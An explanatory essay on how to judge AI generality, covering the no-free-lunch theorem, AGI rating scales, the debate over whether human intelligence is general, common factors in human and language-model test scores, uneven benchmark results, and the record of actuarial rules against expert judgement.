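Claims about what a person or system can do now need different evidence from claims about what they could learn to do. To find out whether a translator can translate contracts from Polish, an employer can give her some contracts. To find out whether she could learn to, the employer would have to know how long she took to learn her other languages and how much teaching she had. A sales claim that a system "can handle" invoices might mean either that it processes them correctly now or that it could after someone has corrected its first five hundred mistakes.

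### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. People often cite these results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

A small example illustrates the main idea. Someone who has studied many mushrooms must classify the last two, A and B, as poisonous or not. Each mushroom could be either, so there are four possible worlds. The table gives the number of correct answers for three predictors.

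| A poisonous? | B poisonous? | Predicts yes, yes | Predicts yes, no | Predicts no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining predictor, no and then yes, also averages one correct prediction, because any prediction about a mushroom is right in two of the four worlds. Experience doesn't help. Even if the last hundred red mushrooms were poisonous and A and B are both red, giving the four worlds equal weight makes those hundred irrelevant to the next two, so a careful botanist and someone who always bets against the evidence would do equally well on average.

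But the four worlds are not equally likely. Suppose that, after a hundred poisonous red mushrooms, the chance that both A and B are poisonous is 70 per cent, and each of the other three worlds has a 10 per cent chance. Predicting that both are poisonous now gets 1.6 of the two predictions right on average, while predicting that neither is gets 0.4. The theorem shows that a learner must make some assumption about which worlds are likely. It does not show that all assumptions are equally good, and a learner whose assumptions fit our world may still do well at a vast range of tasks in it. Chollet similarly notes that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment.

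Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. Legg and Hutter's is the main one that covers every computable task, but it weights environments by 2^(−K) rather than equally. According to the theorem, a learner needs this kind of assumption, and some agents score much higher than others under this weighting.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This rules out high skill at everything. The argument has less force against a system that covers a large but finite range of tasks, because tasks can share skills. A child who learns to count can use it in shopping, cooking and board games without relearning it for each.

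### Scales for existing systems

People who need to rate actual systems use rougher scales, such as the levels of Morris and colleagues. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that, in the general column of their scale, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "Emerging" and no deployed system had reached "Competent" when they wrote. A general rating depends on which tasks the tester counts, because a system has to meet the standard on most of them.

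Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ordered grades divide breadth more finely, but they are not evenly spaced. Moving from one board game to a family of board games takes a system up one level, and so does moving from most domains of human thought to all of them, though the second step is surely much larger.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. The abilities come from psychologists' theories of human intelligence, and each contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score. The separate scores are more useful than the total, because a system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing new memories would score 90 per cent but be useless as an assistant to anyone who needed it to remember the previous day's conversation. The list also fits people better than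 machines, since a machine may have only some of the skills that make up a single ability in people.

Boris Kriuk's monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (May 2026) proposes that a system is narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever its circumstances call for different behaviour. This definition does not require counting tasks, and its criterion is what *Generative AI vs. AGI* treats as a practical sign of narrowness. Narrowness then comes in degrees, so a system that needs a hundred interventions is narrower than one that needs ten.

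Kriuk also offers an adaptivity index, which counts the settings a person has to choose for each new task:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of such settings the system needs, h_max is the number for a specialist system that experts tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, while the new system needs 5 and performs 90 per cent as well, the index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.9, or 0.81.

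This helps a delegator consider who will do the work when something changes. A fraud detector that needs five engineers to retrain it every quarter is less independent than its accuracy suggests. However, Kriuk's definition makes language models mostly narrow, because people have to write instructions for them. He accepts this result, but it is odd, since a new secretary also needs to know how her employer likes letters and nobody would call her a narrow specialist for that. Counting interventions also gives a one-line instruction the same weight as a month of retraining. Kriuk calls the index crude, and the book reports no experiments with it.

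He recognises that his index does not measure breadth. A program that solves one family of equations and chooses all its own settings would score highly on that family, though it can do nothing else. The table compares the scales by applying them to Stockfish. Morris and colleagues published the rating in the first row, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Scale | What it measures | Stockfish |
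|---|---|---|
| Performance levels | Skill compared with skilled adults | Level 5, narrow |
| Degrees of generality | Range of domains, from 0 to 5 | 1 |
| Ability profile | Ten human mental abilities | About 0 per cent |
| Adaptivity index | Freedom from human tuning, times relative performance | About 0 across board games |

### Whether human intelligence is general

All these scales except Kriuk's use people as a standard for generality. In December 2025 the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.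 Two months later LeCun co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which set out his side at length.

Chess is their main example. LeCun said that people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. They say we think otherwise because we compare him with other people.

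All of this is true, but it concerns strength, and generality is about breadth. A person could be worse than some machine at every task and still be able to learn more kinds of task than any of those machines. Carlsen's losses to Stockfish don't count against his generality, because he can clearly learn chess to a useful standard. Hassabis made a related reply, that it is amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are better evidence of breadth, but they took many people over many generations, so they are weaker evidence of what one person can do.

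LeCun's side could make a stronger case with the examples in Chollet's paper. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple rule: always go next to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look almost the same, but only finding a short route resembles anything our ancestors had to do. People also pack flat shapes together well, do less well in three dimensions, and are effectively unable to do it in four. In these examples, human competence declines as tasks become less familiar, as a specialist's would.

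Still, a person who hears the rule about the farthest point can follow it, and one who can program a computer can have it pack shapes in four dimensions. Chollet grants that tools and cooperation extend what people can do, but he thinks they do so gradually and fall far short of making people's abilities universal. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that other animals echolocate and that people cannot do it at a high level. Some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, even though humans did not evolve to do this.

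Hassabis's other argument is that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation any computer can. Hassabis concludes that, in theory, brains and these models can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

The theory allows far more time than anyone has. Deep Blue examined 36 billion positions for an average move. A person could follow its program with pencil and paper, but at one position a second, such a move would take more than 1,100 years. Goldfeder and colleagues object more generally that with finite memory, time and attention, we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

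Another problem with the argument is that a machine that can carry out any calculation may still be a very poor learner. An old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but nobody considers it generally intelligent. It can run any program that fits in its memory, though only after someone has written it. Learning means finding a suitable program from experience, and by the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner can do this reliably only if its assumptions suit the problem.

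Neither side's favourite argument works, but the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". The remaining dispute over whether people are general is largely about what the word means. "General" ordinarily means broad compared with the alternatives. General hospitals and general stores, for example, do not offer everything. Chollet therefore does not contradict himself when he calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", although Goldfeder and colleagues object that he does. If "general" required competence at every computable task, no physical system could qualify, and the word would be useless for distinguishing a person from a chess program.

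The substantive questions are what people can and cannot learn, how long they take to learn it, and whether researchers should use the human range as their target. Goldfeder and colleagues argue the last point more convincingly. Human abilities came from one evolutionary history and don't cover some valuable tasks, so matching people at everything is an odd goal for someone who wants a machine to do what people cannot.

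### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. An SAI could learn to outperform humans at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They think SAI is achievable with finite resources because it only has to be able to learn each task, not have every skill at once.

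Defining the goal by learning has a clear advantage when future tasks are unknown. But SAI's tasks include everything people can do and more, so the "specialised" alternative is broader than most definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks are useful, and mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards. Caring for a dying relative, for example, could meet one standard but not the other.

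Researchers who measure generality by speed of learning reject checklists of skills because the list of possible tasks never ends, but they still have to choose some tasks for the machine to learn. If a system picks up ten new board games in an afternoon, that is good evidence that it will learn an eleventh. How much evidence it is that the system will learn to run a warehouse depends on whether machines with the abilities needed for board games also tend to have the abilities needed for that job.

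## Whether skill at one task predicts skill at another

Employers and universities use performance at some tasks to predict performance at others. A law firm that hires someone for her exam results expects her to be good at things the exam did not cover, such as calming an angry client. That is reasonable only if people who do well in the exam also tend to have those other abilities. Expecting the same of a language model that passes the exam is reasonable only if models that pass tend to have those abilities too, and findings about people may not apply to models.

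### Correlated abilities in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when neither helps to predict the other, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later research, which found overwhelmingly positive correlations across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

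Even when test scores are positively correlated, a person's score on one test can leave a lot of uncertainty about their score on another. Suppose the correlation between any two tests is 0.4, scores follow a bell curve, and a candidate beats 84 per cent of people on one test. The best guess is that she beats about 66 per cent of people on another, but there is about a 33 per cent chance that she is below average on it. An average of several tests is a better guide. If she beats 84 per cent of people on the average of ten such tests, the chance that she is below average on an eleventh falls to about 23 per cent.

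Factor analysis summarises many correlations at once. The analyst puts all the tests on a common scale and looks for a single number per person that reproduces as much of the variation in scores as possible. In one common version, principal component analysis, this number is a weighted sum of the person's test scores. If every pair among ten tests has the same correlation r, this sum accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the variation. That is 10 per cent for unrelated tests, 46 per cent for a correlation of 0.4, and 100 per cent for identical tests.

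Spearman called the common factor general intelligence, or g. According to Krakauer, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, and luck on the day. Different sets of tests rank people nearly the same way on g, with correlations above 0.95 in one study. Scores on g also predict job performance and educational attainment, so an employer who gives candidates a broad test learns something about how they would do at tasks the test doesn't include.

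### Explanations of the general factor

Spearman thought g was a real quantity, a kind of mental energy that people bring to every task. Later psychologists have proposed other common causes, such as the speed at which the brain processes information. If some people's brains are consistently faster than others' and speed helps on every test, scores on different tests will correlate.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind contains a hundred small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on a random forty of them. Any two tests will share sixteen processes on average, or 40 per cent of those each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.4. Factor analysis of ten such tests will produce a general factor that accounts for 46 per cent of the variation, even though the example assumes no general ability.

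Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more from a science book, and the words she picks up there make the next book easier. Through thousands of such interactions, abilities that were unrelated in infancy could become correlated by adulthood.

All of these explanations fit the basic pattern of positive correlations, so that pattern can't show which is right. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical regularity called g, which is well established, from the claim that a single capacity causes it, which is still disputed. Similarly, a cost-of-living index summarises the prices of bread and rent without causing them to rise.

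An employer choosing among people can ignore this dispute, because the correlations hold whatever causes them. The cause matters when applying the correlations to a machine, because a machine may do a task without the abilities a person needs for it, as Deep Blue did with chess.

### The narrowness of expertise

Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than weaker players do, but they are only slightly better at remembering random ones. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Later experiments found that masters do keep a small advantage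 on random boards.

Chase and Simon's explanation was that a master has learned thousands of common arrangements of pieces and remembers a position as a few familiar groups, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately. The master's skill depends on knowledge of chess, so there is no reason to expect it to help with remembering faces or shopping lists.

Practice at one task can improve performance at a similar task, which psychologists call near transfer, or at a very different one, which they call far transfer. Chess lessons that improve a child's mathematics would be an example of far transfer. *Your move*, a study of chess and school mathematics, describes an earlier meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet that had seemed encouraging. The meta-analysis covered 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who had chess instruction and 2,433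 who did not. The chess groups did better on cognitive and academic tests by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, looked at chess, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They again found small to moderate benefits, but the benefits were smaller in better-designed experiments. A good design includes an active control group, in which the other children also get a new and interesting activity. Without one, the chess group might improve only because its members enjoyed the attention. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, concluded from later meta-analyses that cognitive training has zero overall effect on very different tasks, with little or no real difference between types of training. *There is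 No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a similar conclusion about general perceptual and cognitive training for athletes.

These findings are compatible with Spearman's. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* cites a meta-analysis in which chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher than other people on skills such as planning and reasoning. One likely reason is that people who already have these skills are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Similarly, basketball players are taller than average because tall people are more likely to take up the sport and succeed, not because playing makes them grow.

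A correlation between two skills across people does not show transfer, in which practising one skill improves the other. If a firm hiring a planner knows only that one applicant is strong at chess, it has a weak reason to prefer her, but no reason to send its existing planners on a chess course.

The lack of far transfer also clarifies the sense in which people are general. They can learn chess, mathematics and cooking, but they mostly have to learn each one separately, and being good at one gives them little of the knowledge they need for the others. Skills such as reading are useful in many jobs largely because those jobs involve reading.

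A test score is also weaker evidence of other abilities if the candidate prepared specifically for that test. A student who memorised last year's answers can get a high score without the abilities that normally go with it, and so can a machine trained for one benchmark.

### Common factors in language-model scores

Researchers can run the same analysis on machines by treating each language model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Burnell and colleagues did this in 2023. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. They called it achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks seemed to measure what models had learned more than how well they reasoned about new problems.

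Work from 2026 mostly finds that a single factor accounts for even more of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70 per cent in a different set of results, but finds that up to three factors are larger than chance would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a common factor in tests of creativity.

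| Source | Subjects | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological research | People | Many sets of tests | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

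The percentages are only roughly comparable, because they depend on the number of tests and the statistical method. But they are far too high for the benchmarks to be measuring unrelated abilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) says many leaderboards are based on the naive assumption that the abilities are unrelated.

Krakauer's figure is the highest, and the sample is small. The five benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and advanced science. Part of the 90 per cent reflects the date of release, since later models were better at everything than early ones. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor still accounted for 77 per cent. A model that did well for its date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

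Krakauer also thinks models are becoming more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the common factor's share was 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. The last group contained only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm the change. The fall could also be explained by models from the same few months tending to be close in ability, which shrinks correlations.

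Krakauer's evidence that models trade one ability for another is also weaker than it looks. After subtracting the common factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. But subtracting that factor is here almost the same as subtracting each model's average, which leaves five scores that must add up to about zero, so if one is high, others must be low. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests at least two narrower abilities.

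### Why a common factor can reflect size

For language models, the most obvious common cause is scale. Companies make models larger and train them on more text, which improves most abilities at once. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

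Kearns tested this on a large set of public results. The thesis's statistical model assumes that size affects an AI model's abilities, which in turn affect its scores, and makes some allowance for errors in the benchmarks. The dominant factor disappeared in this analysis, which fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. The statistical model also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an earlier method that uses principal components of other benchmark scores in place of size. So there seem to be separate abilities behind the common factor, which are hard to tell apart because size raises them together.

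Even a perfect common factor would not show that any one model is equally good at everything. The percentage scores of three imaginary models on three tests can illustrate this.

| Model | History questions | School arithmetic | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Medium | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Large | 90 | 70 | 30 |

Every correlation here is exactly 1, and one factor accounts for all the variation, but the large model still miscounts the objects in 70 per cent of the pictures. Factor analysis does not reveal this because it measures each score against the average for that test, so a test that every model does badly on looks like any other. It shows which models are better than others, but not whether the best one is good enough for someone who needs objects counted.

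The same is true of human test scores, but with people we know from a lifetime of experience which other skills to expect. Law firms don't test whether a competent lawyer can count the mugs on a table, because they already know the lawyer can.

Larger models are not better at everything, either. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects exceptions from earlier research, including benchmarks on which larger models do worse, problems on which more reasoning steps lower accuracy, and performance that collapses once a problem passes a certain complexity. A buyer who switches to a larger model should expect better results on most tasks, but would be wise to recheck the ones that matter.

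### Uneven ability in current models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is one of the strongest general models, but its scores are very uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 specialist questions across more than a hundred subjects. Astra scored 57.2 per cent on it with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0, according to OpenAI figures that noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces.

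| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer specialist questions in many subjects | 57.2% |

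Scores differ between tests partly because some tests are harder. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) explains that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam automatically rejected any question that the models of the time could answer, which guaranteed low scores at first. Human experts score around 90 per cent, but only in their own fields, and nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects. A score of 57 per cent may therefore reflect broader knowledge than any person has.

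A change in two models' ranking from one task to another is better evidence of unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on a general index from the research group Epoch AI. Astra's mathematics score of 170 is a record, but it trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so someone who needs a program written could choose badly by picking the model with the higher overall score. The overall order also depends on who compiles the index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Fable 5.1.

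The two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on a model's surroundings. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of tests that began with Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring divides the number of actions a good first-time human player takes by the number the model takes, then squares the result. A model that finishes a level in twenty actions when the human needed ten scores 25 per cent on that level, so Astra's score of 62.7 is not the percentage of games it solved.

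A harness is the software that presents each game to the model and carries its moves back. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at medium effort, the model scored 38.6 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.4 per cent with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize says the adapter helps a model remember without giving it instructions on how to play. Much of the apparent inability to learn new games therefore came from losing earlier reasoning.

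OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but at first did poorly on the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes the improvement to two settings that preserve the reasoning and condense the record. A buyer who connects the same model to a poorer harness should not expect the published score.

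A harness can also contain the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a harness built by hand for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The skill belonged largely to the people who built the harness, as with Deep Blue.

Training for a particular kind of test can raise scores on it without improving performance as much on similar tests. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of similar puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined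 rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, Opus 5 resembles the chess master, who does well as long as the arrangement is familiar.

A newer benchmark, from the Google DeepMind paper *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), covers the other end of the range, tasks so easy that people expect no failures. It has 544 simple prompts in groups of four close variants. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right on every attempt at every variant in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent, and the worst of the 18 models tested scored 18.6 per cent.

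The study included only starting prompts on which at least one of five models had already made a mistake, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Still, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less there than with text. A firm that wants a model to read gauges in photographs would therefore learn little from the model's score in mathematics.

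### Modelling unevenness

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" for this pattern, and the economist Gans (2026) tries to model it mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Gans imagines tasks arranged along a line. The model has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them from the nearest known point on each side. For a task at distances a and b from those two points, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). Halfway across a gap, this error grows with the gap's length, from 0.5 for a length of 2 to 2 for a length of 8.

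Gans compares the line to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Suppose the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but 80 per cent of a walk across the bridge is on long spans, so the average length of the span under the walker's feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If she considers an average above 6 metres unsafe, she will wrongly judge the bridge safe when the engineer reports an average of 5. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points fall at random, the gap around a typical task averages twice the length of the average gap.

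In this model, making an AI system larger adds pylons. Doubling their number would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span the walker is on to 3.4 metres. Every part of the bridge would be safer, but she would still spend 80 per cent of her walk on the longer spans. Gans concludes that scaling raises reliability without making it more even, which would explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

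The conclusion depends on where the pylons go. Gans places them at random and assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, but companies can add training where their customers have the most work. That would shorten the spans people use most, so a typical user might meet fewer errors than the paradox implies. The paradox also applies only to tests that give every gap equal weight. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users bring them would give an accurate average, although users still could not learn from it which of their own tasks fall in a gap.

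Gans's model describes unevenness but does not explain how a particular network develops gaps. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) investigates this using a small artificial task whose correct intermediate steps are known. The network receives a series of boards and has to predict what kind of board comes next. This requires adding up certain numbers on the current board and combining one of the totals with information from earlier boards. The network learned to do the addition well for some boards and poorly for others, which accounted for part of the unevenness in its predictions. Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires in a large language model, so they cannot easily check whether its failures begin in the same way.

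## Where rules and specialist models beat experts

A general model's overall score is weak evidence about any one task, but people can measure how often a specialist system is right at its own task and compare that with an expert's record. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the 1920s, mostly with actuarial rules, which are fixed formulas that turn recorded facts about a case into a prediction. For example, a car insurer uses one to set a premium from a driver's age, postcode and past claims. These rules do at least as well as trained professionals at many kinds of prediction, which is the strongest argument for letting a narrow system make a decision.

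### Clinical and actuarial prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of combining facts. In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts and forms a judgement. In actuarial prediction, a formula combines them. Both methods can use the same facts, including some that only a person can supply, such as a nurse's rating of how agitated a patient is.

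Meehl found about twenty studies that compared formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as success at college and violent behaviour. The formulas did at least as well as the people in almost every study. They used only part of the information that the clinicians had, as Kahneman and Klein (2009) point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

The evidence has grown since then without changing much. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared formulas with clinicians. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 and the clinician in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled such studies and found that formulas were about 10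 per cent more accurate on average. The split depends on how large a difference counts as a win. In the 2000 analysis, formulas won in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent.

Nearly half of these comparisons were ties, so formulas did not usually beat experts by a wide margin. When the two tie, there is still reason to use the formula if it costs less. A psychologist may need an hour to assess a patient, whereas a clerk can add up a score in a minute. The formulas' advantage was about the same over experienced clinicians as over beginners. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which many people would expect to be their strength.

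### Why simple rules win

One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, and people often don't. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements, using the weight the clinician seemed to give each score. The formulas were more accurate than 26 of the 29 clinicians. A formula contains no knowledge that its clinician lacks, so its advantage has to come from applying the same weights every time, while the clinician's weights may shift after a bad night or a memorable patient.

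People also find it hard to weigh different kinds of fact against each other. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed useful information but failed to combine it well.

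Extra facts can also distract people from the most useful one. In another study that Dawes discusses, 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 44.4 firms correctly, or 74 per cent. Sorting the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 48 right, or 80 per cent, and only nine officers beat it. A single ratio chosen after the results are known may look good by luck, but formulas that other researchers tested on new firms also reached about 78 per cent.

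### Dawes's equal-weight rule

A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a linear model proper if a statistician had chosen the weights to fit past outcomes as closely as possible, usually by regression. In an improper model, the weights come from somewhere else, such as a guess or a decision to make them all equal.

Suppose a psychology department has one place left and two applicants. The first has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test, and an average college grade of 3.3 out of 4. The second has 680 and 3.7. If the department added the raw numbers, grades would barely affect the total, because GRE scores run into the hundreds. It first has to convert each number into its distance from the average applicant in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. The applicants' scores in this table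 are from Dawes. The averages (650 and 3.5) and standard deviations (75 and 0.25) are invented.

| | GRE | Converted | Grades | Converted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 750 | +1.33 | 3.3 | −0.80 | 0.53 |
| Second applicant | 680 | +0.40 | 3.7 | +0.80 | 1.20 |

With equal weights, the second applicant gets the place. If the department counted the GRE double, the first would win by 1.87 to 1.60, so the weights can decide a close case. They matter much less across a whole pool of applicants. If test scores and grades are unrelated, a ranking that counts test scores double still has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts grades double. If test scores and grades have a correlation of 0.4, the correlation between the two rankings rises to 0.91.

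Dawes tried an equal-weight rule on 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, using their GRE scores, their grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The totals correlated at 0.48 with the ratings professors later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale, and a sample that small is weak evidence by itself. But Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan found the same pattern in other data. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

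| What people had to predict | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
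| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The random-weights column is the most surprising. Dawes and Corrigan chose whether each fact counted for or against the outcome, then set the size of its weight at random. The formulas still did at least as well as the average judge in every row.

Equal weights even beat regression when data were scarce. The Illinois study had 90 students and ten facts about each, or nine students per fact. With so few cases, regression partly fits chance patterns in the sample. Dawes thought it needed 15 or 20 cases per fact. Regression did better than equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and eleven test scores.

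An expert still has to choose which facts to record and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

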